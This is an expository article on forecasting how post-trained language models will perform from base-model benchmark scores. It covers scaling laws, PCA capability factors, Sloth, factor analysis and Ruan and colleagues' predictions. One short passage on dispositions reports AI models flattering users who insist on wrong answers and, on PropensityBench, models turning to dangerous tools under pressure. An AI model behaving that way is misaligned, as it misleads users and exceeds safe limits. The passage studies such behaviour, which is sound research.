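# Predicting Post-Trained Model Behavior from Base-Model Measurements: Observational Scaling Methods

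## Base models, post-training and what is to be predicted

Observational scaling methods are statistical techniques that predict a language model's performance on a task from existing models' scores on other tasks. They grew out of the scaling law, a fitted curve that shows roughly how much a model improves when it is trained with more computation. Fitting a scaling law requires a series of purpose-built training runs, which few researchers can afford, whereas published benchmark scores are free. Researchers now want to use the same methods for a harder problem, which is to predict how a fully trained model will behave using only measurements taken partway through its training.

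### From base model to finished model

A *base model* is a language model that has not yet been post-trained. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter run on text that they pick for its maths, code or question answering. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining for the model of the same name, which the Allen Institute for AI released with all its data and intermediate versions. A base model continues the text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper.

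Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software tools. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three methods that current developers typically combine. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts with good responses, so that the model learns the format and style of an answer. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A widely used form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a second model trained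 to imitate human rankings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

A *recipe* is the data, methods and order of stages that a developer uses in post-training, and one base model can go through several. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the recipes used on the smaller Olmo 3 base model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through SFT on about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and finally RL. The Instruct version, which answers directly, branched off after Think's SFT stage and trained on another 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. The RL-Zero versions skipped SFT and DPO. A forecast of how Olmo 3 will do after post-training therefore needs to specify the recipe.

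### Why developers want a forecast

For Olmo 3, pretraining still took more compute than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 GPU-days. SFT, DPO and RL together took about nine days. The team then ran RL for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce an improved Think model, which added about 4,700 GPU-days for one stage of one recipe. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes RL as the most compute-intensive stage of modern post-training. RL also uses hardware inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes that RL reaches 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining and SFT, because RL spends so much time generating text.

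Post-training a base model also usually costs more than a single run. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times to find good settings, because they found the theory of post-training, especially RL, too undeveloped to predict them. A developer with six candidate base models would have to repeat that search for each one to learn which was best. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, calls the choice of a base model a high-stakes decision because developers learn how capable the model is as an agent only after investing further in it.

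Running an agentic test on a base model is a poor way to predict how the model will score after post-training. An agent has to produce a correctly formatted command, read the result, and repeat this perhaps dozens of times. Base models do not do this reliably, and five of the six that Yu and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, solved none of the problems. A score of zero does not distinguish a model that lacks programming skill from one that has the skill but formats its commands incorrectly.

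Milder versions of the problem affect ordinary tests. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) found that one small maths model often failed to give a final answer in the required format, and that on many problems part of the apparent gain from RL came from fixing this. The size of the distortion varies by test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared official base models with the best post-trained models of similar training compute. The base models did nearly as well on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but far worse on hard maths problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

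### Scaling laws and the S-curve

Developers already forecast one thing well, the *loss*: a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. A *compute scaling law* relates loss, or some other error, to the amount of training. In the simplest form, for models within one family,

log(error) ≈ α + β · log(C),

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and β is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same proportion. The best-known refinement, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla, separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

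L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 data points from a published figure, and their fit to these gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

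For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.18 + 0.17, or about 2.17, so the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of around 11%. Making both model and data ten times larger multiplies compute by a hundred and lowers the loss to 1.97, which raises that probability to about 14%. The uncorrected constants give a similar loss for the larger model, 1.92, but they imply a very different best ratio of training tokens to parameters, about 70 compared with about 20 for the corrected constants.

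Loss has no natural ceiling. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so a straight line through accuracy scores will sooner or later predict 110%. The usual remedy is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into that range:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid σ(x) gives 0.12 at x = −2, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 2. As an invented example, suppose a model family's accuracy on some test follows σ(1.5 · log₁₀C − 33). Accuracy is then 18% at 10²¹ FLOP, 50% at 10²², 82% at 10²³ and 95% at 10²⁴. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the quantity inside the sigmoid, but accuracy rises by 32 points, then 32, then 13. Zhang and colleagues add a floor and a ceiling to this curve. Multiple-choice tests need the floor because guessing gets some answers right. They fit the curve to the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores, so it shows what good post-training can reach from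 a given amount of pretraining. At 10²⁴ FLOP the curve reaches 83% on IFEval and 54% on hard maths.

Forecasts go wrong at the flat left end of the S-curve, because scores that are all near zero give little information about when performance will start to rise. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), sigmoid fits missed aggregate benchmark scores by an average of 6 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in scale. Performance on individual tasks was much harder to predict.

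Compute scaling laws are also hard to fit in practice, because each model family turns compute into ability at its own rate and most published families contain only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) try to solve this problem by replacing compute with a few ability measures that they extract from benchmark scores and can compare across families.

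### How to tell whether a forecast worked

Most papers in this literature evaluate a predictor by its correlation with the outcome across a set of models. *Pearson correlation* (r) ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictor and outcome follow a straight line. *Spearman correlation* (ρ) is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the predictor orders the models.

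If five base models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test, and the same models score 12, 14, 17, 25 and 80 after post-training, their order is unchanged, so Spearman's ρ is 1. Pearson's r is only 0.81 because the last model's jump to 80 makes the relationship nonlinear. Swapping the post-training scores of the two weakest models lowers ρ to 0.90 but r only to 0.80.

Yu and colleagues found that their base-model tests correlated with ten post-trained models' scores on a multilingual programming benchmark, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.93 to 0.98 but a linear correlation (r) of only 0.82 to 0.85. Gemma 4 26B caused the gap. It scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% on the multilingual benchmark, and it dropped only one place because it was already second from last. Rank is enough for choosing among base models, but a high ρ doesn't show whether the chosen model will clear a given threshold.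 Neither coefficient gives the size of the error in percentage points, and both are rough with only ten models.

### Three predictions under similar names

A developer has measurements of several base models and wants to know how each will perform after post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) formalizes this problem as finding, for base models θ₁ to θₙ and a task T, a score that is computable on the base models alone and predicts the performance of PostTrain(θ, T).

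A base model's current score on a task only partly indicates how well it will do after post-training. *No Second Run* (2026) tracked models during post-training and found that, for most of them, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data, with a different starting point and slope for each model. For example, suppose one model starts at 40 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in data, while another starts at 30 and gains 15. Their scores will be equal after one tenfold increase, and the second model will be 10 points ahead after two.

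How well a method appears to predict also depends on whether the target is the final score or the improvement. Duan tested signals available before training, such as the pass rates of the base model and of a larger model in the same family, on maths problems that two base models rarely solved. The signals captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it depends heavily on the base model's existing ability, and this can make a method look better than it is.

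*Predicting a post-trained model's performance on harder tasks from its scores on simpler ones.* Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on agent benchmarks from its results on ordinary tests of knowledge, maths and programming. Every score in that analysis came from a post-trained model, but they describe agent performance as predictable from "base model capabilities", where "base" means the model underneath the agent software. Readers could easily mistake this for a prediction from scores measured before post-training.

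*From plain prompting to a prompting technique.* The same paper predicts how much base models gain on school maths problems from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Ruan and colleagues call this a "post-training" technique because a user applies it after the model exists, but it changes none of the model's parameters. Their success is therefore evidence about prompting and doesn't show what SFT, DPO or RL would do to the same models.

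Only the prediction from a base model to its post-trained successor is a forecast of post-training made before post-training happens.

### Abilities, tendencies and averages

The predictions discussed so far concern *capabilities*, or what a model is able to do, but safety questions mostly concern *dispositions*, or what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Much of the literature calls these "propensities", and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. If a model names the right capital city when a user asks neutrally, but then agrees when the user insists on the wrong one, it has the capability to answer correctly and a disposition to flatter.

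Dispositions may not fit the methods above. More capability never hurts, so success rises along an S-curve as capability grows. But Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that tendencies often have an ideal range. They ask a model to choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars. An overcautious model takes the 10 dollars and a reckless one tries for the 500, so both fail. Their formula therefore multiplies a rising sigmoid by a falling one, which produces a hill-shaped curve.

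The objection applies only to how a tendency affects success at a task. A researcher can still fit an S-curve to the rate of a behavior itself, such as how often models flatter users, but that rate may not change with general ability. On *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models under pressure resort to dangerous tools, the tendency to do so was largely unrelated to general ability.

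Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object that researchers usually reduce a tendency to one average, which shifts with the mix of situations in the test. Two models may each give in to a mistaken user on 20 of the same 100 questions. If their failures are unrelated, though, they will have only about four of those questions in common, and a developer who fixed one model's failures would leave most of the other's in place. The *item-level pattern* is which questions bring out the behavior, and a forecast can get the average right but miss this pattern entirely.

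Duan's maths experiments show such a pattern in a capability. He compared post-training runs by different groups on the same two base models. Because runs vary by chance, he first worked out how well any predictor could do, by splitting the runs on one base model into halves and measuring how far the halves agreed on which problems had improved. On the 152 problems he could compare across both base models, this ceiling was about 0.9 for each, so independent runs on the same base model largely improved on the same problems. But the correlation of gains between the two base models was 0.25.

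## Extracting capability factors from benchmark scores

Ruan and colleagues measure ability with *capability factors*, a few numbers per model that summarize most of the differences in benchmark scores. They calculate these factors with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most across models. PCA needs only a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and public leaderboards already supply most of the entries.

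### From a table of scores to components

The table below gives invented results for four models on tests of knowledge, maths and code. Its last two columns show the PCA output.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Maths (%) | Code (%) | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 23 | 23 | −27 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 31 | 21 | −9 | −9 |
| C | 50 | 49 | 39 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 70 | 57 | 37 | 27 | −3 |

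PCA first subtracts each test's average, which is 50 for knowledge, 40 for maths and 30 for code. Model C's scores become 0, 9 and 9. PCA then finds the weights that spread the models' weighted sums as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the spread. Here the best weights are 0.67 for knowledge, 0.67 for maths and 0.33 for code, so model C's score on the first component is 0.67 × 0 + 0.67 × 9 + 0.33 × 9 = 9. This component accounts for 90% of the variance in the table.

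PCA then computes a second weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, and it accounts for the other 10% of the variance. Real tables always have some variance left over, and the researcher decides how many components to keep.

The researcher also has to interpret the components. All the weights in the first are positive, so "general ability" is a natural name. The second contrasts maths and code with knowledge, and it helps to separate models B and C, which have the same knowledge score but differ by 18 points on both of the other tests. These interpretations are not unique, though, because any rotation of the two components, such as their sum and difference, would also reproduce the table exactly. PCA picks this pair only because it requires the first component to explain as much variance as possible.

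Many analysts also standardize the table, dividing each column by its standard deviation so that every test has the same spread. In the example, this raises the weight of code in the first component from 0.33 to 0.56 and lowers the component's share of the variance from 90% to 87%. Ruan and colleagues only subtract the averages, so benchmarks with a wide spread have more influence on the components. Among their base models, scores range from about 24% to 79% on the knowledge test MMLU and from about 32% to 60% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

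PCA can't handle empty cells, so the researcher has to fill them first. Ruan and colleagues start with the column's average, run PCA, replace the average with the value that the first component implies, and repeat until the value stops changing. If model C's code score were missing, the procedure would start at 27 and settle at about 29.5, while the true score is 39. Filling gaps from a general factor makes models with missing scores look more typical than they are, which hides the specialists that a second or third component is supposed to pick out. Ruan and colleagues had gaps in less than 1% of their table, so this hardly affects their results, but it could matter a great deal in a table with more gaps.

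### The components of 77 base models

Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, three tests of common sense (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande), a multilingual test similar to Winogrande (XWinograd), school maths (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval). The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%.

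PCA would return components even from a table of random numbers, so these figures need a baseline. With 77 models and eight unrelated, standardized benchmarks, the first component would account for roughly 20% of the variance by chance, and the first three for about half. The structure in the real table is far stronger, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks generally do well on the others.

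Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They call the second "reasoning", since it emphasizes maths and code, and the third "programming". The later names are less certain, because another method, which allows no negative weights, produced a different set of components, including one that they interpret as language understanding.

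The result also depends on which models go into the table. Scores on TruthfulQA fall from 48% to 33% between the smallest and largest models in the Pythia family, but rise from 38% to 60% in the Qwen1.5 family. TruthfulQA would therefore get a negative weight in "general capability" in a table of families like Pythia, and a positive weight in a table of families like Qwen1.5. On MMLU, every Pythia model scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so differences in general capability within that family come from easier tests such as HellaSwag, where scores rise from 27% to 70%. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage of the first component, which keeps rising across about five orders of magnitude of compute while single benchmarks stay near chance or saturate. But it also means the component measures different skills in weak models and strong ones.

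Instruction-tuned models, analysed separately, gave components similar to those of base models, and three of them explained 98.6% of the variance. The two groups can have the same factors even if post-training changes which models score high on them, so the similarity doesn't show that a base model's factor scores predict those of its post-trained successor.

### Compute and efficiency

The link back to scaling laws is a straight line. For a model m in family f, Ruan and colleagues propose

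S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f,

where S_m is the model's list of component scores, C_m is its training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are a slope and a starting point for each component, specific to the family. Within each family, the line for the first component had an R² above 0.9, meaning that compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The fit was generally looser for the second and third components.

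An R² of 0.9 is easy to reach in a small family. A line fitted to three models evenly spaced in log compute will reach it whenever the middle model falls between about 21% and 79% of the way from the weakest to the strongest. Larger families, such as Pythia and OPT with eight models each and Qwen1.5 with seven, provide better evidence.

From these lines, Ruan and colleagues conclude that all families share one space of capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. For example, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, matches Llama-2 7B on MMLU (44%) with about 1/72 of the training compute. Ruan and colleagues point out that Phi's developers trained it on text that other models had generated, and that the compute figure excludes the compute used to generate that text. "Efficiency" therefore includes data quality, uncounted compute and anything else that sets one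 family apart.

A model family's efficiency varies by skill. CodeLlama-70B and Qwen-72B used almost the same compute, about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but CodeLlama scores 60% on MMLU and 55% on HumanEval, while Qwen scores 77% and 37%. The equation allows for this by giving each family its own slope and intercept for each of the three components, or six coefficients in all. But a family of three models has only nine component scores to fit those six coefficients to, so the claim that families differ only in efficiency rules out less than it seems to.

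### Factor analysis and the number of factors

Psychologists have long used a close relative of PCA, *factor analysis*, to study human intelligence. It assumes that

score = loadings × factors + error,

where the loadings play the role of PCA's weights and each test has its own error, such as a quirk of its answer format. PCA has no error term, so it treats every quirk as part of some component. Factor analysis also lets the factors correlate with each other, as human abilities do.

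Studies applying the method to language models have found different numbers of factors. David Ilić (2023), cited by Ruan and colleagues, found that a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. A later study by Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into categories from a theory of human intelligence. Kearns (2025) reports in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that they couldn't get an acceptable fit with those categories. They ended up with one general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a narrower one for reading, writing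 and specialist knowledge.

The evidence for Burnell and colleagues' three factors is thin. One standard measure of fit was 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and the team attributed this to having so few models. Their sample also mixed base models with eight instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. The negative correlation makes sense, since tuning a model to answer questions can make it worse at predicting ordinary text. So when a sample mixes both kinds of model, part of the apparent difference in ability reflects which models have been post-trained.

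### *Sloth*: estimating skills and efficiency together

Ruan and colleagues extract components first and relate them to compute afterwards. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, estimate both at once. Their aim is also more ambitious, because they want to predict the scores of a large model before anyone trains it. *Sloth* appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and its method has two equations. The first gives the expected score of a model from family i on benchmark j:

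score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) · σ(λ_j · θ_i + b_j).

Here γ_j is the score that guessing would earn, σ is the sigmoid, θ_i is the model's list of skills, λ_j says how much the benchmark draws on each skill, and b_j reflects how easy the benchmark is. The second equation gives the model's level on skill k from its number of parameters s and training tokens t:

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 · log(s) + β_k2 · log(t) + β_k3 · log(s) · log(t).

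Only α_ik, the family's efficiency at skill k, differs between families, while all families share the slopes β. This is a much stricter version of the claim that families differ only in efficiency, but it means that a single small model is enough to estimate a new family's efficiencies. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, *Sloth* also needs only 159 coefficients, compared with 396 for fitting a separate compute curve to each benchmark with its own starting point for each family. In the most flexible version, Maia Polo and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a rising curve learned from the data.

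For the main test, they held out one family at a time, except for its smallest model, and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The 12 benchmarks came from two versions of a public leaderboard. *Sloth*'s average errors were about as low as those of the best alternatives, or lower. The results for one family, Yi-1.5, show where the accuracy came from. On the six benchmarks of the older leaderboard:

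| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One compute curve for all families | 11.0 |
| Compute curve with a starting point for each family | 2.3 |
| Parameters and tokens, with no shared skills | 1.8 |
| PCA, three components predicted from compute | 3.9 |
| *Sloth*, three skills | 1.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing how efficient the family is, and the shared skills add almost nothing. The PCA method in the table is Maia Polo and colleagues' adaptation of a method that Ruan and colleagues designed for models that already exist. On DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, *Sloth* did worse than the compute curve with a family starting point, with an error of 9.5 points compared with 6.9. This may be because a family trained mostly on code doesn't improve along the same slopes as general-purpose ones.

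Maia Polo and colleagues used three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, though they describe the names as subjective. They also prove that the scores don't determine a unique set of skills, because rotating or stretching the skills and adjusting the loadings to match leaves every prediction unchanged. They therefore chose the version that was easiest to interpret. The interpretation also depends on the number of skills, since instruction following blends into the others with two and is no longer interpretable with four.

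Treating parameters and tokens separately improves on using a single compute figure, because the two may affect different skills. In *Sloth*, reasoning depends mainly on model size, while knowledge depends on both size and tokens. But the resulting advice on allocating compute is hard to believe. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted equations predict the best reasoning at 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens, and the best knowledge at 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Both token counts lie at the edge of the range that Maia Polo and colleagues allowed, so their limits determined the answer rather than any balance between size and data.

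Instruction following is the skill that post-training changes most and compute explains least. Instruction tuning raised it strongly in every family that Maia Polo and colleagues plotted, and the gains varied far more than those from extra parameters or tokens. Instruction tuning improved reasoning in some families and worsened it in others, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it affected knowledge. To account for these effects, *Sloth* treats the base and instruction-tuned versions of a family as two families, each with its own efficiency. It can therefore extrapolate from a small post-trained model to a large one, but it can't predict how post-training will change a family that nobody has post-trained yet.

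### Is the first component just model size?

In the thesis, Kearns asks whether these factors have *construct validity*, that is, whether they measure the capabilities they are named after. Kearns objects that the dominant factor, whether it comes from PCA or ordinary factor analysis, is a stand-in for model size. Kearns also objects that PCA has no error term, so it fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks in the table and generalizes badly to new ones.

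Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the newer leaderboard, using 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, puts size into the equations explicitly:

θ_j = w · log(n_j) + u_j

transformed score_ij = λ_i · θ_j + e_ij.

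Here n_j is the number of parameters in model j, u_j is the part of its capabilities that size doesn't explain, and e_ij is the error on subtask i. The transformation subtracts the guessing rate and converts the score to log-odds, which undoes the flattening of the S-curve near its floor and ceiling. In this statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an artifact of model size.

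The thesis's own results suggest a different explanation, which is that transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns transformed the scores but left out model size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance, and adding size made almost no difference. A linear method applied to scores that follow an S-shaped curve evidently merges factors that separate once the curve is straightened. Ruan and colleagues' analysis has the same problem because it runs PCA on raw scores.

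Model size explained slightly less than half (47%) of the variance in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from differences in the amount of training data, another part of scale that parameter count doesn't measure. Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B are nearly the same size, but Llama-3 was trained on more than seven times as much text. In Ruan and colleagues' table, Llama-3 8B scores 66% on MMLU and Llama-2 7B scores 44%.

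The most direct evidence that the components capture more than model size is a prediction test. Kearns held out each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the held-out subtask on the weakest 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, in log-odds units, was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using PCA and 1.16 using the structured capabilities model.

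The advantage of the structured model over PCA is much less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but Kearns found that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That calculation treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask is more sensitive, but it still gives a p-value of only about 0.18. One subtask, which involves working out when a person could have been at a place, accounts for 70% of the gap. Without it, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for PCA. The comparison also used transformed scores for the structured model and raw scores for PCA, so even a clear advantage would not have shown whether the error term or the transformation was responsible. Running PCA on the transformed scores would separate the two effects.

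## Predicting harder tasks from capability factors

Capability factors are useful for forecasting only if they predict scores that weren't used to calculate them. Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks where models seem to improve suddenly, on agent benchmarks, and on the gains from prompting techniques. Other researchers have since used related methods to forecast how well the best agents would perform a year later, and how well a model with a given amount of pretraining can perform after post-training.

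### The regression

Ruan and colleagues model a language model's accuracy on the target task as a sigmoid of a weighted sum of its factor scores:

accuracy ≈ (1 − h) + h · σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's scores on the first three principal components. The weights β and the intercept α come from a least-squares fit to models whose accuracy on the target task is already known. The number h, which must lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for a floor. In most of the experiments, the best value was 1, meaning no floor. All model families share the same weights, so a researcher can fit one curve to dozens of models instead of fitting a separate curve to the three or four models in each family.

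In an invented example with two factors and no floor, the weights are 1.2 and 0.5 and the intercept is −1. A model with factor scores of (0, 0) has a weighted sum of −1, so its predicted success rate is σ(−1), or 27%. A model with scores of (2, 1) has a sum of 2.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.9, which gives 87%. Raising the first factor by 1 always multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3, but the success rate rises more near the middle of the curve. The weaker model goes from 27% to 55%, and the stronger one from 87% to 96%.

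Each factor is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the fitted equation can be rewritten with one weight per benchmark. For AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, the largest weights are 2.63 on HumanEval (programming) and 2.34 on MMLU (knowledge), and none of the others exceeds 0.82. Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability is especially important for agents.

That's plausible, but the weights are weak evidence for it. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a multilingual common-sense test, has by far the largest weight, 34.3, while the closely related Winogrande has a weight of −8.0. It is hard to see why multilingual common sense would help with subtraction while English common sense would hurt. More likely, the benchmarks are so strongly correlated that the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on the fit, so the equation can predict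 well even if its weights mean very little.

### Equivalent compute

A weighted sum of 1.9 means nothing to most readers, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into *equivalent compute*: the amount of training compute that a chosen reference family would need to match the model on the target task. They first calculate the weighted sum P for each model in the reference family and fit a line to those values,

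P = w · log₁₀(C) + b.

They then solve this equation for C, using the P of whichever model they want to convert.

Suppose the reference family in the invented example has w = 1.5 and b = −34. The model with P = −1 has an equivalent compute of 10²² FLOP, since (−1 + 34) / 1.5 = 22. The model with P = 1.9 has an equivalent compute of 10^23.93, or about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If its developer used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, it is about four times as efficient as the reference family on this task. Its equivalent compute would differ on another task because the weights would differ.

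The conversion changes the units but not the predictions. Ruan and colleagues use Llama-2 as the reference family. It has only three sizes, and the largest used ten times as much training compute as the smallest. Outside that range, equivalent compute is an extrapolation from three points. Their AgentBench curve, for example, reaches 50% at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 400 times the compute of the largest Llama-2. Nobody knows whether a Llama-2 model trained with that much compute would have scored 50%.

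### Tasks that seem to improve suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models performed near chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities "emergent". If such jumps are real, researchers can't predict them from weak models' scores. Ruan and colleagues argue that a steep S-curve looks like a jump when researchers have only a few models. Their fitted curve for three-digit subtraction rises from 3% at 10²² Llama-2-equivalent FLOP to 31% at 3 × 10²² and 89% at 10²³. A model family with sizes ten times apart in compute could have no model in the middle of that curve.

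To test whether the curve can be estimated from weak models alone, they fitted the regression to the 47 base models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the 30 base models trained with more. They also ran the PCA on only the 47, so the test models did not influence the factors. Splitting by compute only roughly separates weak models from strong ones. Phi-2, one of the 47, scores 58% on MMLU, while CodeLlama-34B, one of the 30, scores 55%.

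The main targets were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many of the 47 models were close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, which made the prediction too easy. For those tasks, Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed the school maths test GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate the factors.

The factors predicted the stronger models much better than training compute or model size did. The researchers repeated the comparison with between 5% and 60% of the models held out, splitting them either by compute or by accuracy on the task. Across these cutoffs, three factors had a much lower overall error than either measure of scale in seven of eight set-ups. Training compute predicts poorly because model families differ so much in efficiency, but restricting the fit to one family didn't reliably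 help. When the researchers extrapolated from compute within Qwen1.5 or within OPT, each family gave an accurate prediction on one task and a poor one on another.

The method did less well on some tasks. On transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the predicted curve didn't match the true trend, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar. On Persian questions, the confidence intervals were wide because few of the weak models used in the fit scored above chance.

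Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama-3.1 405B. The equations predicted performance well on the "emergent" tasks. They were somewhat inaccurate for GSM8K with ordinary prompting, but still better than predictions from compute. This is good evidence that the researchers hadn't tuned the curves to the models they already had.

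But the equations need the new model's own benchmark scores as input, so nobody could have used them to predict Llama-3.1's subtraction performance before Meta had trained the model and someone had run the standard benchmarks on it. The method lets researchers skip a difficult evaluation of a model that has already been trained.

### Agent benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues also predicted performance on two agent benchmarks, using the overall score on AgentBench and the average success rate on AgentBoard. They used instruction-tuned models, both open ones such as Llama-2-Chat and proprietary ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They couldn't split the models by compute because the developers of the proprietary models hadn't disclosed how much they used, so they held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark. These included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

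The predictions for these models were close, even though the models scored more than 10 percentage points above every model in the fit. This is impressive, but it rests on at most three models, the top tenth of the 27 instruction-tuned models on the researchers' list. When the researchers made prediction harder by holding out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the predictions followed the general trend but were too low.

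All the input scores came from post-trained models, and Ruan and colleagues didn't test whether base-model scores could replace them. Post-training can change those scores considerably. In their tables, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scores 8 points higher than the base model on HumanEval and 9 points lower on MMLU. These two changes cancel almost exactly in the AgentBench equation, but a different post-training recipe could produce changes that don't.

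### Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

Ruan and colleagues predicted the gain from a prompting technique by fitting one curve to models' scores without it and another to their scores with it, then taking the gap between the curves. They did this for GSM8K with the same 47 and 30 base models, again leaving GSM8K out of the factors. For chain-of-thought, the prompt contained eight examples with worked reasoning. For self-consistency, the model generated five chains of reasoning and the researchers took the most common final answer.

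Their fitted equations imply the following GSM8K accuracies:

| Method | At the compute of Llama-2 7B | At the compute of Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 6% | 17% |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain-of-thought adds about 10 points to the weaker model's score and 44 to the stronger one's, while self-consistency adds 1 and 5. A researcher who tried chain-of-thought only on small models would badly underestimate how much it helps larger ones. The curves fitted to the 47 models predicted the performance of the 30 stronger ones accurately, and did so better than curves based on compute or model size.

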